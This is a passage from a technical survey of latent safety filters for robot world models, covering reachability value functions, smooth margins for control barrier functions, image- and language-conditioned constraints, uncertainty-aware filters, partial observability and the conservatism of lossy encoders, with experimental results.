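Nakamura and colleagues suggest that vision-language models could take over the labelling. In *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026) tested eleven such models on 250 failures and 250 safe cases, where a failure meant that a named object had been disturbed. The most accurate model overall, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, recognised only 56.4% of the failures, and five of the eleven recognised fewer than 10%. This task is harder than spotting sweets on a table, because even a small displacement counted as a failure and views from a single moment do not show where the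 object stood before.

Mootz and colleagues distinguish three ways to use the labels. Engineers can train a classifier on a finished world model, include the labels in the world model's own training, or train a separate encoder only on the labels. The choice matters because a filter can distinguish two states only if their latent representations differ.

### Solving the safety equation in imagined rollouts

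The discounted safety Bellman equation still applies when the latent z replaces the state and the world model replaces the dynamics. If the world model predicts a distribution of next latents, the equation averages the value function over that distribution.

A grid over 544 variables would be too large to compute, so Nakamura and colleagues approximate V with reinforcement learning. The world model generates imagined training runs without moving a robot, so once the recordings exist, the robot can learn to avoid spills without causing more. Each run starts from the encoding of a recorded observation, because an arbitrary list of 544 numbers may not correspond to any real scene. In the car experiment, a run ends after 25 steps so that the predictions don't drift too far from the training data.

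Averaging makes this filter less cautious than a worst-case one. Suppose an action has a 90% chance of leading to a value of 1 and a 10% chance of leading to a value of −1. The average is 0.8, so the action appears safe. Seo and Bajcsy instead search for the worst plausible prediction. They report that failures fell from 44% to 13% in their filtering experiment on a real robot arm.

During operation, the world model predicts the next latent from the current observation and the proposed action, and the filter applies the switching rule to that latent's value. The threshold was 0.4 in the simulated manipulation task and 0.3 on the real arm. Margins in these tasks lie between −1 and 1, so the thresholds leave considerable room for error.

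### A simulated car

Nakamura and colleagues first tested the method on a problem with a known solution. A simulated car drives at a constant 1 metre per second and must steer around a circular obstacle with a radius of 0.5 metres. The latent filter received an image and the car's heading, and its world model learned from 2,000 recordings of random steering. A second filter learned its value function with the same reinforcement learning software but received the true state, dynamics and margin. The correct answers came from a solution computed on a grid.

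| | Filter with the true state | Filter with images |
|---|---|---|
| Safe states called safe | 77.1% | 75.9% |
| Safe states called unsafe | 0.8% | 2.1% |
| Unsafe states called unsafe | 20.9% | 21.7% |
| Unsafe states called safe | 1.1% | 0.3% |
| F1 score | 0.987 | 0.984 |
| Safe starts from which the fallback policy avoided the obstacle | 246 of 250 | 240 of 250 |

The F1 score combines the share of states called safe that are safe with the share of safe states that the filter recognises. The two filters' scores are almost equal, but their errors differ. The image-based filter missed about 1.4% of the unsafe states, compared with 5% for the filter given the true state, and raised more false alarms. The result shows that the image-based filter lost little accuracy in a simple scene with plentiful data. It does not show that images are better than the true state, because another training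 run could shift the balance between the two kinds of error.

In another experiment, the recordings contained only straight driving and left turns. The resulting filter classified states as unsafe if the car could avoid the obstacle only by turning right. The lack of right turns made the filter too cautious, but other gaps in the data could make it too permissive. Nakamura and colleagues note that the world model can predict failures only if some of the recordings show unsafe states.

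### Lifting a block without toppling its neighbours

In the second test, a simulated arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones. It counted as a failure if a red block tipped to within 1 radian of the table surface. The task policy had learned from rewards for lifting the green block and penalties for toppling the red ones. The classifier was trained mostly on this policy's runs, plus 200 human demonstrations of safe and unsafe behaviour.

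One recorded sequence shows the difference between the failure set and the unsafe set. The classifier flagged only the end of the sequence, at step 28, when the red blocks had fallen. The value function had already turned negative at step 14, when the blocks began to tip.

The comparison method, SQRL, comes from constrained reinforcement learning. It estimates the risk of future failure and switches to a low-risk policy when this estimate reaches a threshold. SQRL used the same world model and classifier, so the comparison isolates how each method evaluates the future. Each row covers 50 runs.

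| | Lifted safely | Toppled a block | Did neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task policy alone | 64% | 36% | 0% |
| SQRL, threshold 0.1 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| SQRL, threshold 0.05 | 8% | 22% | 70% |
| Latent safety filter | 80% | 20% | 0% |

The latent filter reduced failures from 18 to 10. If it had no effect, a difference this large would still occur by chance in about one comparison in ten. The stricter version of SQRL had 11 failures, but it almost always kept the robot from finishing the task. The latent filter's main advantage over it is therefore that the robot could finish. Nakamura and colleagues describe SQRL as extremely sensitive to its threshold, but they report the latent filter at only one threshold, so the table does not show whether it is less sensitive.

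One in five runs still failed with the filter. On their project page, Nakamura and colleagues attribute such failures to the world model mispredicting an action's consequences.

### An open bag of sweets

The third test used a real Franka Research 3 arm with one camera on its wrist and another facing the scene. Of the 1,300 recordings used to train the world model, 1,000 showed random movements, 150 showed the arm grasping the bag without a spill, and 150 showed it spilling sweets.

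An operator first controlled the arm remotely. When the operator held the bag by its closed end and pulled it up sharply, the filter overrode the motion. The filter slowed side-to-side movements of the bag but allowed them to continue, and it did not intervene when the operator lifted the bag by its open end, which is safe.

The same filter then supervised two policies, each trained on 100 demonstrations. One had learned a safe grasp at the middle of the bag. The other had learned to lift the bag by its closed end, from demonstrations in which an internal seal kept the sweets from falling out. Without the seal, this motion usually spills the sweets. Each condition had 15 runs in which the policy grasped the bag, and a single fallen sweet counted as a failure.

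The filter reduced the number of spills by the unsafe policy from 11 to 4. In three of those four spills, the policy dropped one sweet, and in the fourth it spilled 24% of the contents. Without the filter, the unsafe policy often spilled about 85%. The safe policy dropped a single sweet in one of its 15 runs, both with and without the filter.

If the filter had no effect, chance would produce a difference as large as 11 to 4 in only about 3% of such experiments, so the filter probably helped. How much it helped is much less certain. With 4 spills in 15 runs, a 95% confidence interval for the true spill rate extends from about 8% to 55%. For the safe policy, one spill in 15 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to 32%, so 15 runs could easily be too few to reveal moderate harm from the filter. The experiment also counted spills, not completed lifts, so a filter that stopped the robot from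 lifting the bag would also have reduced the count.

Nakamura and colleagues also replayed a recorded unsafe motion with bags that were absent from the training data. The filter prevented spills from green and purple bags of the same sweets, and from the original bag on a black cloth. It failed with two kinds of M&M's, which come in stiffer bags. With one kind, it intervened before the sweets fell but could not prevent the spill. The results probably differ because the pretrained encoder represents a differently coloured bag much like the original, while the transition model has learned only how the original bag moves.

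### Why a yes-or-no label gives no useful slope

The latent safety filter is a switching filter. To make the gentler corrections of a CBF filter, it would need a way to tell which of two safe actions is safer, and a classifier trained on yes-or-no labels does not provide one. The classifier's margin is close to its maximum for almost every safe image and close to its minimum for almost every failure, with a steep drop in between. V is the lowest future margin, so it is almost flat as well.

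The robot that brakes in front of a wall is an example of this effect. Suppose the margin is −1 if the robot has hit the wall and 1 otherwise. At speed 3, the robot needs 6 units to stop, and the values are as follows.

| Distance to the wall | V with distance as the margin | V with a yes-or-no margin |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 6 | 1 |
| 9 | 3 | 1 |
| 6 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | −1 | −1 |

At a distance of 9, holding the speed takes the robot to 6. If the CBF rule requires the robot to keep at least half of V, the filter rejects this action under the distance margin, because V would fall from 3 to 0. Under the yes-or-no margin, V stays at 1, so the CBF filter accepts the action and behaves just like a switching filter.

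Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues express the connection as a bound on steepness. The *Lipschitz constant* L of a function is the most that its value can change per unit of distance between two states. Let L_ℓ, L_V and L_f be the constants of the margin, the value function and the dynamics. If γL_f is below 1, then

L_V ≤ L_ℓ · max{ 1, (1 − γ)/(1 − γL_f) }.

The proof compares two states one unit apart. If the current margin determines the value, the values differ by at most L_ℓ. Otherwise, the robot can take the same action in both states, and the next states are at most L_f apart. The values then differ by at most (1 − γ)L_ℓ + γL_f L_V. Bounding L_V by this sum and solving for L_V gives the second term of the bound.

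A gentle margin therefore guarantees a gentle value function, but only under a demanding condition. With the discount factor of 0.995 used on the real arm, the condition allows one step to increase the distance between two states by at most about 0.5%. Even the braking robot violates this, because two robots at the same distance from the wall whose speeds differ by 1 start 1 unit apart and are √2 units apart after one step. Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues concede that the assumptions may not hold in a world model, and that contact can make the bound weak. The theorem is better understood as motivation for their method than as a guarantee for it.

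### Training a latent CBF

Their method obtains a smoother margin from the same yes-or-no labels. It adds two terms to the classifier's loss:

λ₁ (average ℓ over failures − average ℓ over safe images) + λ₂ · average of (|∇ℓ| − β)².

The first term pushes the margins of safe and failed images apart. The second measures the slope of ℓ at random points on straight lines between safe and failed latents, and penalises deviations from a small target slope β. These terms don't determine where ℓ is zero, because adding a constant to ℓ changes neither. The original classifier loss, with δ now set to zero, places that boundary between safe images and failures.

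The method also changes the data used to learn the action-value function Q. Half of the imagined runs follow the fallback policy and half follow the task policy, so Q becomes more accurate for actions the task policy is likely to propose. In a test with a fixed unsafe lifting motion, the filter trained without this mixture produced erratic movements and spilled sweets in 20% of the trials. However, training with the mixture requires access to the task policy, and a very different policy may need a new filter.

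To find a correction, the filter samples actions around those of the task policy and the fallback policy, evaluates Q for all of them, and chooses the acceptable action closest to the task policy's. Evaluating 7,600 actions took about 10 milliseconds. Predicting the next latent for each action took 115 milliseconds for only 30 actions, which is far too slow, and 50 actions exceeded the memory of a 48-gigabyte graphics card.

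In a simulated car test with two obstacles, the new loss reduced the largest step-to-step change in the margin by 86%, while F1 rose from 0.981 to 0.991. The unfiltered policy avoided the obstacles in 41 of 100 runs. The next table gives the average change to the turn rate in the steps where a filter intervened.

| | Classifier margin | Smooth margin |
|---|---|---|
| Switching filter | 1.5 rad/s | 2.0 rad/s |
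| CBF filter | 1.3 rad/s | 1.1 rad/s |
| Runs without a collision | 97% | 100% |

Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues highlight that with the smooth margin, the latent CBF's average correction was 45% smaller than the switching filter's (1.1 versus 2.0), compared with 13% smaller with the classifier margin. But part of the 45% difference arose because the smooth margin made the switching filter's corrections larger. Compared with the original switching filter, the latent CBF's corrections were 27% smaller. The averages also don't show how often each filter intervened.

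The results on the real arm are more convincing. The task policy had learned both safe and unsafe ways to grasp the open bag, and the trials began from three positions that led to different behaviour. Each entry is the share of 20 trials in which the robot lifted the bag without a spill.

| | Policy always spills | Policy never spills | Policy usually spills | All trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0% | 100% | 15% | 38% |
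| Switching filter, smooth margin | 10% | 100% | 5% | 38% |
| CBF filter, classifier margin | 0% | 100% | 15% | 38% |
| CBF filter, smooth margin | 100% | 100% | 40% | 80% |

None of the three filters allowed a spill in its 60 trials, so every failure was a trial in which the robot never lifted the bag. The CBF rule with the classifier margin did no better than switching, which is good evidence that the latent CBF did better because of the slope of its value function. From the position in the third column, the latent CBF still stalled in 60% of the trials. Its corrections sometimes took the arm into situations that the imitation-trained task policy could not handle.

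Even the switching filter prevented every spill here, whereas the earlier latent filter allowed 4 in 15 runs, so the CBF rule cannot explain the improvement. The newer world model used a more recent image encoder and was trained on 735 recordings, some made with the task policy itself, and either change may have helped.

### Giving the constraint as an image

A filter trained to prevent spills covers only that failure set, so a new constraint requires a new value function. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) instead trains one filter that takes the constraint as an image at run time. For example, when a robot arm is sweeping objects across a table, a user can specify where the objects must not end up by providing an image of them there.

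AnySafe computes the margin from the similarity between the current scene and the constraint image:

ℓ(z; c) = −sim(g(z), g(c)),

where z is the current latent, c the latent of the constraint image, and sim the cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point in the same direction and −1 for opposite ones. The *projector* g is a small network that keeps the features relevant to failure. It is necessary because two raw latents can be similar for reasons that have nothing to do with the constraint. A scene belongs to the failure set if its margin is at or below a threshold δ.

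Conformal calibration sets the threshold δ from held-out pairs of images that the user considers close enough to count as the same failure. During training, random images from the recordings serve as constraints, so the value function V(z; c) learns to handle many of them. The threshold can change without retraining, because lowering the margin by a constant everywhere lowers V by the same constant. Minimums, maximums and averages all preserve such a shift. For the braking robot, requiring 2 units of clearance lowers every value by 2.

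Agrawal and colleagues tested AnySafe on the simulated car with 50 constraint images. The fixed filter was trained and tested only on an obstacle in the centre.

| | F1 score | Unsafe states missed | Safe starts kept safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed latent filter | 0.980 | 4.1% | 90.8% |
| AnySafe | 0.971 | 8.2% | 92.4% |
| AnySafe without the projector | 0.933 | 48.0% | 83.6% |

AnySafe kept the car safe about as often as the fixed filter, but it missed twice the share of unsafe states. The calibration allowed only 0.5% of failure pairs to be missed, but its guarantee covers the similarity measure, not the errors that arise when reinforcement learning estimates V. Changing the threshold adjusted the filter's caution as intended. For failure radii of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 metres, the closest approach averaged 0.38, 0.48 and 0.57 metres, respectively.

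Agrawal and colleagues replayed 30 motions in which a real arm swept sweets across a table towards various forbidden regions. With AnySafe, the sweets were inside the forbidden region in fewer than 2% of the recorded states. Three fixed filters, each trained for one region, often failed because many constraint images showed places that none of them covered. In a separate example, the forbidden region lay between two of the regions those filters were trained for, and only AnySafe detected the danger.

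AnySafe works only with constraint images like those in the world model's training data. It also needs numerical similarity scores to train the projector. In both experiments, the scores were based on positions, either the car's coordinates or the centre of the sweets in the image. It is unclear how to score how close a bag is to spilling, so AnySafe gains flexibility partly by returning to failures that are easy to measure.

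### Giving the constraint in words

Tabbara and colleagues train a filter on written constraints such as "avoid the milk box". Its encoder comes from π0.5, a vision-language-action policy, and combines the camera images, the arm's position readings and the text into one latent. They take the training margins from distances in the simulator because the vision-language models had proved unreliable at recognising failures.

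In 50 simulated scenes per task, the filter reduced collisions with the named objects from 76% to 46% of runs when the arm moved a block, and from 84% to 72% when it wiped a surface. It also made the arm much worse at both tasks. Successful block placements fell from 100% to 40%, and the share of dirt removed fell from 62% to 6%. The filter responded to which objects the text named. In a separate test of the moving task, the arm touched an object that the text did not mention in 74% of runs and the forbidden object in 26%. With objects not in the filter's training data, collisions with the forbidden object rose to 52%.

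A version that received exact object positions instead of images still collided in 46% of the moving runs and 48% of the wiping runs. In the moving task, it collided as often as the version that used images, so better vision would probably not solve the problem there, though it might help with wiping.

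## Errors of the world model and information the latent leaves out

A latent safety filter can accept a dangerous action for two reasons. The world model may predict a harmless outcome because its training recordings contained nothing similar. Or the latent may leave out something that safety depends on, such as the temperature of a pan, so the filter treats a dangerous situation and a safe one alike. In that case, the filter can fail even if the world model predicts every latent correctly.

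### Wrong predictions outside the recordings

*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) describes a simulated car that must stay out of a circular and a rectangular region. None of the recordings showed the car entering the rectangle. When the world model predicted such a drive, the imagined car jumped out of the rectangle to a safe place. A value function trained on these predictions learns to rate driving into the rectangle as safe.

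The jump also makes the error hard to detect, because the predicted latent resembles an ordinary scene and a test for unusual latents tends to accept it. Seo and colleagues therefore test the transition, meaning the current latent together with the proposed action.

For this they train an *ensemble*, a group of five or ten small networks that start from different random weights and learn to predict the next latent from the same recordings. The networks tend to agree on transitions like those in the recordings and to differ elsewhere. Each network outputs a mean and a variance, because some outcomes are random even in familiar situations. The disagreement score u is the entropy (a measure of spread) of the pooled predictions minus the average entropy of the individual ones. For two networks that predict a single number with the same standard deviation σ and with means Δ apart, the score is

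u = −ln[ (1 + exp(−Δ²/4σ²)) / 2 ].

If the means are 1 apart and σ is 0.5, u is 0.38. If σ is 5, u falls to 0.005, because a gap of 1 means little when both networks predict outcomes with a standard deviation of 5. A simpler score that only compares the means would be the same in both cases, so using it would confuse ordinary randomness with a lack of data.

A conformal rule sets the threshold ε to limit false alarms. It cannot limit the share of unfamiliar transitions that score below ε, because nobody has a representative sample of them. In the simulations, there is at least a 95% chance that 95% or more of the transitions in a new recording from the same source score no higher than ε.

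### Counting unfamiliar predictions as failures

Seo and colleagues build the score into the reachability problem by changing the margin to

ℓ(z, u) = min{ ℓ(z), κ(ε − u) },

where κ is a positive constant. The failure set now also contains every prediction whose disagreement exceeds ε, and the value function becomes negative wherever the robot can no longer avoid such a prediction.

Suppose the recordings of the robot that brakes in front of a wall contain no distance below 2. If the filter counts distances below 2 as failures, V drops by 2 everywhere, to x − 2 − v(v + 1)/2. At x = 8 and v = 3 this is 0, so the robot has to brake at once, and it stops at 2. An alarm that only checks whether the next prediction is unfamiliar would come too late. If the robot holds its speed, it moves to 5 and then to 2, and the alarm goes off only at 2, where the next predicted distance, −1, is outside the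 recordings.

If even the fallback action scores above ε, the robot halts and asks a human for help. In a test with a block tower, the robot kept working when the target block had a new colour but halted when the scene looked very different from the training images.

The benefit depends on how much the recordings leave out. In one experiment, a simulated car had to avoid a circular obstacle. The training data were 1,000 drives by an expert controller that never entered the unsafe set, plus a varying number of random drives. The table shows the filter's balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of safe and unsafe states it classified correctly.

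| Random drives added | Ordinary latent filter | Uncertainty-aware filter |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 84% |
| 10 | 79% | 93% |
| 50 | 84% | 93% |
| 100 | 75% | 92% |
| 500 | 97% | 97% |

With enough random drives, the ordinary filter was as good as the uncertainty-aware one. The uncertainty-aware filter also benefited from the car's true position, which Seo and colleagues used to exempt driving off the edge of the map from the penalty. Driving off the edge was safe but unfamiliar, and the disagreement score cannot distinguish unfamiliar situations that are safe from those that are dangerous.

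In a simulated task, a robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without dropping the top one. Each row covers 1,000 starting conditions.

| | Safe success | Failure | Not finished | Actions overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task policy alone | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Ordinary latent filter | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| Uncertainty-aware filter | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| Same, with the simpler score | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

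The simpler score prevented slightly more failures but left far more runs unfinished, as one would expect if it also reacts to ordinary randomness. With a different task policy, trained by imitation, the ordinary filter raised the failure rate from 44% without a filter to 51%, while the uncertainty-aware filter lowered it to 15%.

Seo and colleagues used a real robot arm to replay 50 recorded Jenga motions that had toppled the tower. The tower fell in 82% of the replays with the ordinary filter and in 8% with the uncertainty-aware one. Every replayed motion was a known failure, so the test doesn't measure how often the filter would interrupt a safe one.

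### When the ensemble agrees on a wrong prediction

Like the five versions of TaxiNet, the networks in an ensemble can share a mistake. Cao and Bansal (2026) show this in *When World Models Lie* with a simulated car that crosses a slippery patch, where it moves 1.5 times as fast as in the training data. The ensemble's disagreement score was no higher inside the patch than outside and stayed below its threshold until the car hit an obstacle. The score depends only on the latent and the action, and both can resemble the training data even when the car moves differently than it did in training.

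Cao and Bansal instead measure how wrong the model has just been. In every step, they compare the latent that the model predicted with the latent that the encoder computes from the new image. The distance between the two is the prediction error e. The filter then replaces the value of the next predicted latent ẑ with the lowest value in its neighbourhood:

V̄(ẑ) = min of V(z) over all z with |z − ẑ| ≤ r.

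The radius r grows and shrinks with the recent errors. Suppose the braking robot proposes an action that should take it to x = 7 at speed 3, where V is 1. If recent errors in position were about 0.5, the lowest V within r of that state is 0.5 and the filter accepts the action. If they were about 2, the lowest V is −1 and the filter brakes.

*Adaptive conformal inference* sets the radius. It takes the (1 − α_t) quantile of the errors so far and updates α_t after each step:

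α_{t+1} = α_t + λ(α − miss_t),

where miss_t is 1 if the latest error exceeded the radius and 0 otherwise. With α = 0.2 and λ = 0.05, each miss lowers α_t by 0.04, which enlarges the radius, and each step without a miss raises α_t by 0.01. The two effects balance when one error in five exceeds the radius. A cap calibrated on held-out recordings keeps the search close to the prediction, because distant latents may not correspond to any real scene. The filter starts at this cap and relaxes as data arrive.

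Cao and Bansal prove a bound on how often errors exceed the radius, but it is loose. With the settings for their real robot, the bound allows errors larger than the radius in up to 56% of the steps of a ten-second run, and it holds for only three quarters of runs. The bound also applies to prediction errors, not failures. The case for the method therefore depends on its experiments.

In one simulation, an arm had to place a globe on a shelf without toppling a vase. Under normal conditions, the adaptive filter had the fewest failures and a success rate similar to the other filters'. Cao and Bansal then created errors by changing the world model's time step or delaying its images. With these errors, the adaptive filter completed the task most often. The uncertainty-aware filter had fewer failures, but it classified so many situations as unfamiliar that the arm often stalled. The better choice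 between the two depends on how much worse a toppled vase is than an unfinished task.

In the hardware test, a robot arm replayed a motion 480 times, tipping a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. When the arm jerked the tomato out of the pan, both the adaptive and the uncertainty-aware filter prevented many failures, because the jerk was an unfamiliar action and also caused prediction errors. When images arrived ten steps late (about two thirds of a second), the adaptive filter rescued twice as many failing runs as the next best filter. Searching for the lowest value roughly doubled the computing time to 40 milliseconds per step, which is still within the robot's 67-millisecond control cycle.

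Disagreement among the networks can give a warning before the robot acts, but it misses errors that the networks share. The measured prediction error reveals those shared errors only after a prediction has been wrong, which may be too late if the robot is next to an obstacle at the time.

### Dangers that the camera does not show

Both remedies assume that the latent contains what matters for safety. In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) tested what happens when it does not. In one task, a real arm held a pan of wax on a hotplate and had to lift it before the wax exceeded 72 °C. An ordinary colour camera gives little indication of the temperature, which they call an *estimation gap*. In the other task, the arm tilted an opaque bottle that was either empty or filled with rice. The camera shows a spill once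 it happens but not whether one is coming, which they call a *prediction gap*.

With a filter that used only the colour camera, the robot failed to lift the pan in 17 of 20 trials. With an additional infrared camera, it lifted the pan every time. For the rice, Kim and colleagues recorded the failure probability that the world model predicted just before each of 50 spills. The colour-only model predicted a probability below 20% for more than half of the spills. A model that also received data from a touch sensor on the gripper did so only once.

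To detect an estimation gap in advance, Kim and colleagues estimate how much of the uncertainty about the safety label an observation removes. If Y is the label, X the observation and H the entropy, this share is

(H(Y) − H(Y | X)) / H(Y).

For the wax, the colour image removed 22% of the uncertainty and the infrared image removed 80%. Classification accuracy was higher, at 87% and 97% respectively, because a classifier can score well by calling most images safe. For the rice, the colour image removed 96% of the uncertainty, since a spill is plainly visible. The uncertainty measure covers only the present moment, so detecting a prediction gap requires comparing the model's predictions over several steps with what actually happened.

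Such a comparison also helps explain why the arm left the pan on the hotplate. In one test sequence, the colour-only model predicted overheating even though the arm was lifting the pan. If the model predicts that lifting is as dangerous as waiting, the fallback policy won't favour lifting over waiting.

Kim and colleagues corrected this by training the world model to reconstruct infrared images as well as colour images, while still giving it only colour images as input. The new filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials without an infrared camera on the robot. However, it acted earlier than the filter with infrared input, and at more variable temperatures. The model had learned that lifting the pan prevents overheating, which is true at any temperature, but the training couldn't add temperature information to the colour images. The experiment also didn't penalise lifting the pan too early, although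 doing so would matter in real cooking.

For the rice, they left the world model unchanged and calibrated the filter's threshold on the 50 spills to allow a 12% miss rate. The table shows how often each filter then let the arm pour, in 50 trials per entry.

| Sensors | Full bottle | Empty bottle |
|---|---|---|
| Colour camera | 14% | 18% |
| Colour camera and touch | 14% | 60% |

Both filters came close to the permitted spill rate. The colour-only filter did so by blocking 82% of the harmless pours, and it treated full and empty bottles almost alike.

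### When a lossy encoder still allows a guarantee

An encoder is *lossy* if it maps different states to the same latent. In *Latent Safety Filters*, Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian (2026) ask when a filter can still guarantee safety with such an encoder. They call a function of the latent a *certificate* if it doesn't exceed the true margin in any state the robot can reach. A certificate has one value for all states that share a latent, so that value can't exceed the lowest true margin among the reachable ones.

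Their main example has two state variables. The encoder keeps p and drops q, which change at the rates

dp/dt = a and dq/dt = p − kq,

where a is the action and k determines how fast q decays. The true margin is 1 − p − q/2. Suppose p is 0.5, the action is zero, and q starts between −0.5 and 0.8. The latent then stays constant, and a filter that ignores q computes a margin of 1 − p = 0.5 throughout.

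| k | Upper limit of q | Lower limit of the true margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 2 | −0.5 |
| 0 or less | none | none |

If q decays, its effect on the margin is limited. The designer can subtract the largest possible drop, which Mootz and colleagues call the *fibre defect* D, from the value the filter computes. Slower decay requires a larger deduction. Errors of the latent model require a second one, and together they give the bound

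true margin ≥ −(Lγ/α + D).

Here γ is the largest error in the predicted rate of change of the latent, L is the steepness of the barrier function in the latent, and the constant α limits how fast this function may fall. The bound holds only if, for each latent, the barrier function does not exceed the true margin at one chosen reference state.

If k is negative, q can grow without limit. One run may stay safe while another, with the same latents and actions, becomes more and more dangerous. No certificate exists, and no monitor that receives only latents and actions can distinguish the two runs. Ensemble disagreement and measured prediction errors cannot reveal the danger either, because the latent changes exactly as predicted.

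A cart that balances a pole on a 4-metre track shows the same problem in a physical system. If the encoder keeps only the pole's angle and its rate of change, the cart's position has no effect on the latent. Mootz and colleagues simulated two runs with the same pole angle but different cart positions and speeds. The latents were identical throughout, yet the carts left the track at opposite ends, one after 1.8 seconds and the other after 9 seconds.

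This impossibility result holds only if the missing quantity leaves no trace in the latent, it grows, and the margin keeps falling as it grows. If its effect on the margin levels off, a sufficiently cautious certificate exists. If q affects the motion of p, for instance through an extra term cq in dp/dt, a filter with memory can recover q as (dp/dt − a)/c, but with c = 0.01 this multiplies any measurement error by 100.

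For linear systems, engineers can check before training whether a growing hidden component affects the margin, but they need the system's equations, which nobody has for an open bag of sweets. Mootz and colleagues therefore also estimated the deductions from data, using small learned encoders of the cart and pole. The estimated deductions left a usable safe region for 29 of the 30 encoders whose training required the cart's position to be recoverable from the latent, and for none of the 29 trained without this requirement. The latent model's error did not predict this difference, and was slightly larger on average for the better encoders. These results are estimates from samples and concern what a designer could guarantee. In practice, nearly all the encoders kept the cart on the track. The encoders also received the true state instead of images.

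### How many safe actions a latent forces the filter to refuse

Recorded data rarely include the true margin, but they often show whether an action was safe. In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz and colleagues use these safety labels to measure how much a poor latent limits a filter. They group transitions with similar latents and similar actions into *cells*, and consider a filter that makes one decision per cell. The filter must accept or refuse all the transitions in a cell, even if some are safe and others are dangerous. Suppose 100 safe and 20 dangerous transitions fall into four cells.

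| Cell | Safe | Dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 0 |
| B | 45 | 2 |
| C | 30 | 6 |
| D | 5 | 12 |

To accept no dangerous transitions, the filter must refuse cells B, C and D, which contain 80 of the 100 safe transitions. This 80% share is the *overlap*. With a permitted miss rate of 5%, the filter still refuses all three cells, because it may accept only one dangerous transition and cell B contains two. At 10%, it can accept cell B and refuses only 35% of safe transitions. A better encoder could reduce the overlap to 36% without any misses by separating 44 of the safe transitions in cell B from the two dangerous ones.

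Mootz and colleagues compared three encoder designs in a simulated maze, where a planner steers a ball to a goal. The robot's own sensors measure the ball's position and speed, but a randomly placed block appears only in the camera images. When the filter rejects an action, the ball brakes.

The comparison covered the three ways of using safety labels mentioned earlier: a classifier on the planner's unchanged latent, a world model trained with the labels, and a separate safety encoder. All three filters had a permitted miss rate of 2%. The comparison included 600 pairs of scenes. The two scenes in each pair differed only in the block's position, which made the same action dangerous in one and safe in the other.

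| | Planner's latent | World model trained with labels | Separate safety encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | 96–97% | 94–96% | 44–46% |
| Dangerous actions accepted | 1.8% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Accepted among those dangerous only because of the block | 15.3% | 11.6% | 2.9% |
| Scene pairs judged correctly | 0% | 10% | 86% |
| Safe actions refused | 30% | 32% | 16% |
| Goals reached with the filter | 39% | 32% | 72% |

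The overall miss rates are almost the same, but the filters differ greatly in how often they miss danger from the block. The planner's latent contains almost no information about the block, so its filter accepted about one in seven of the actions that were dangerous only because of the block. The bound still held because most dangerous actions involved walls. Without a filter, the planner also reached 72% of the goals, but 37% of all runs ended in contact with a wall and 11% in contact with the block. With the filter that uses the separate encoder, these shares fell to 6% and 1%.

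The overlap is useful for comparing encoders, but its absolute size depends on how the latent is divided into cells. Doubling the number of cells from 100 to 200 reduced the overlap to about 85% for the planner's latent and 37% for the separate encoder. A trained classifier can also make different decisions within a cell, which is one reason the filter on the planner's latent refused 30% of safe actions rather than 96%. The form of the information matters too. The same type of classifier refused more safe actions when it received the full true state (26%) than when it received the separate encoder's latent, which presents the relevant information in a form that is easier to use.

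The comparison covers one maze and one world model. The calibration data came from random actions, so the 2% bound doesn't apply to the actions the planner proposes.

### What data, calibration and sensors can repair

The right remedy depends on where the information about the danger is lost.

| Fault | More data | Better calibration | Another sensor |
|---|---|---|---|
| The recordings lack a situation | Repairs it if the new recordings cover the situation | Cannot bound misses in situations absent from the calibration data | Does not replace the missing recordings |
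| The robot moves differently than in training | Repairs it if recorded after the change | An adaptive radius adds caution once errors appear | Helps if it reveals the change early |
| The encoder drops something that the camera shows | Helps only if training rewards keeping it | Limits misses by refusing safe actions | Unnecessary, since a second encoder can use the same images |
| The sensors do not show a limited danger | Can teach a better response but not its timing | Limits misses by refusing safe actions | Repairs it if the encoder keeps the new signal |
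| A hidden danger grows without limit and leaves no trace in the latent | Cannot repair it with the same encoder | Cannot repair it | Repairs it if the encoder keeps the new signal |

Pairs of scenes that differ only in the dangerous feature, like those in the maze, can help engineers identify the fault. If the two images differ but the latents are the same, the encoder has to change. If the images are also the same, the robot needs another sensor or a record of earlier observations. If the latents differ and the filter still accepts the dangerous action, the error is in the predictions, the failure labels or the learned value function, and more recordings may correct it.

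## Predicting failure from the policy's own outputs

A safety filter needs a model that predicts where each action leads, and a margin or labels that define the failure set. Some monitors need neither and instead compute a score from the policy's inputs, internal computations or outputs. They raise an alarm when the score is unusual compared with earlier runs.

### Inconsistent and scattered plans

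Agia's check for erratic changes between overlapping plans is part of a monitor called Sentinel. If the policy plans h actions and carries out k of them before it plans again, consecutive plans overlap by h − k steps. Because the policy draws its plans at random, Sentinel samples a batch of them at each decision and measures a statistical distance D between consecutive batches over the shared steps. Its score is the sum of these distances since the start of the run.

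The maximum mean discrepancy is one measure of the distance between two batches of plans. It adds the average similarity within each batch and subtracts twice the average similarity between the batches. For example, two plans could have similarity 1 if they pass an obstacle on the same side and 0 if they don't.

| Earlier plans | Later plans | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Half left, half right | Half left, half right | ½ + ½ − 1 = 0 |
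| All left | All right | 1 + 1 − 0 = 2 |
| Half left, half right | All left | ½ + 1 − 1 = ½ |

In the first row the policy is undecided but consistent, and the score doesn't rise. In the second row it reverses its plan, which could steer the robot into the obstacle. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) points out the weakness shown in the third row, which is that the score also rises when the policy merely settles on one of two good options.

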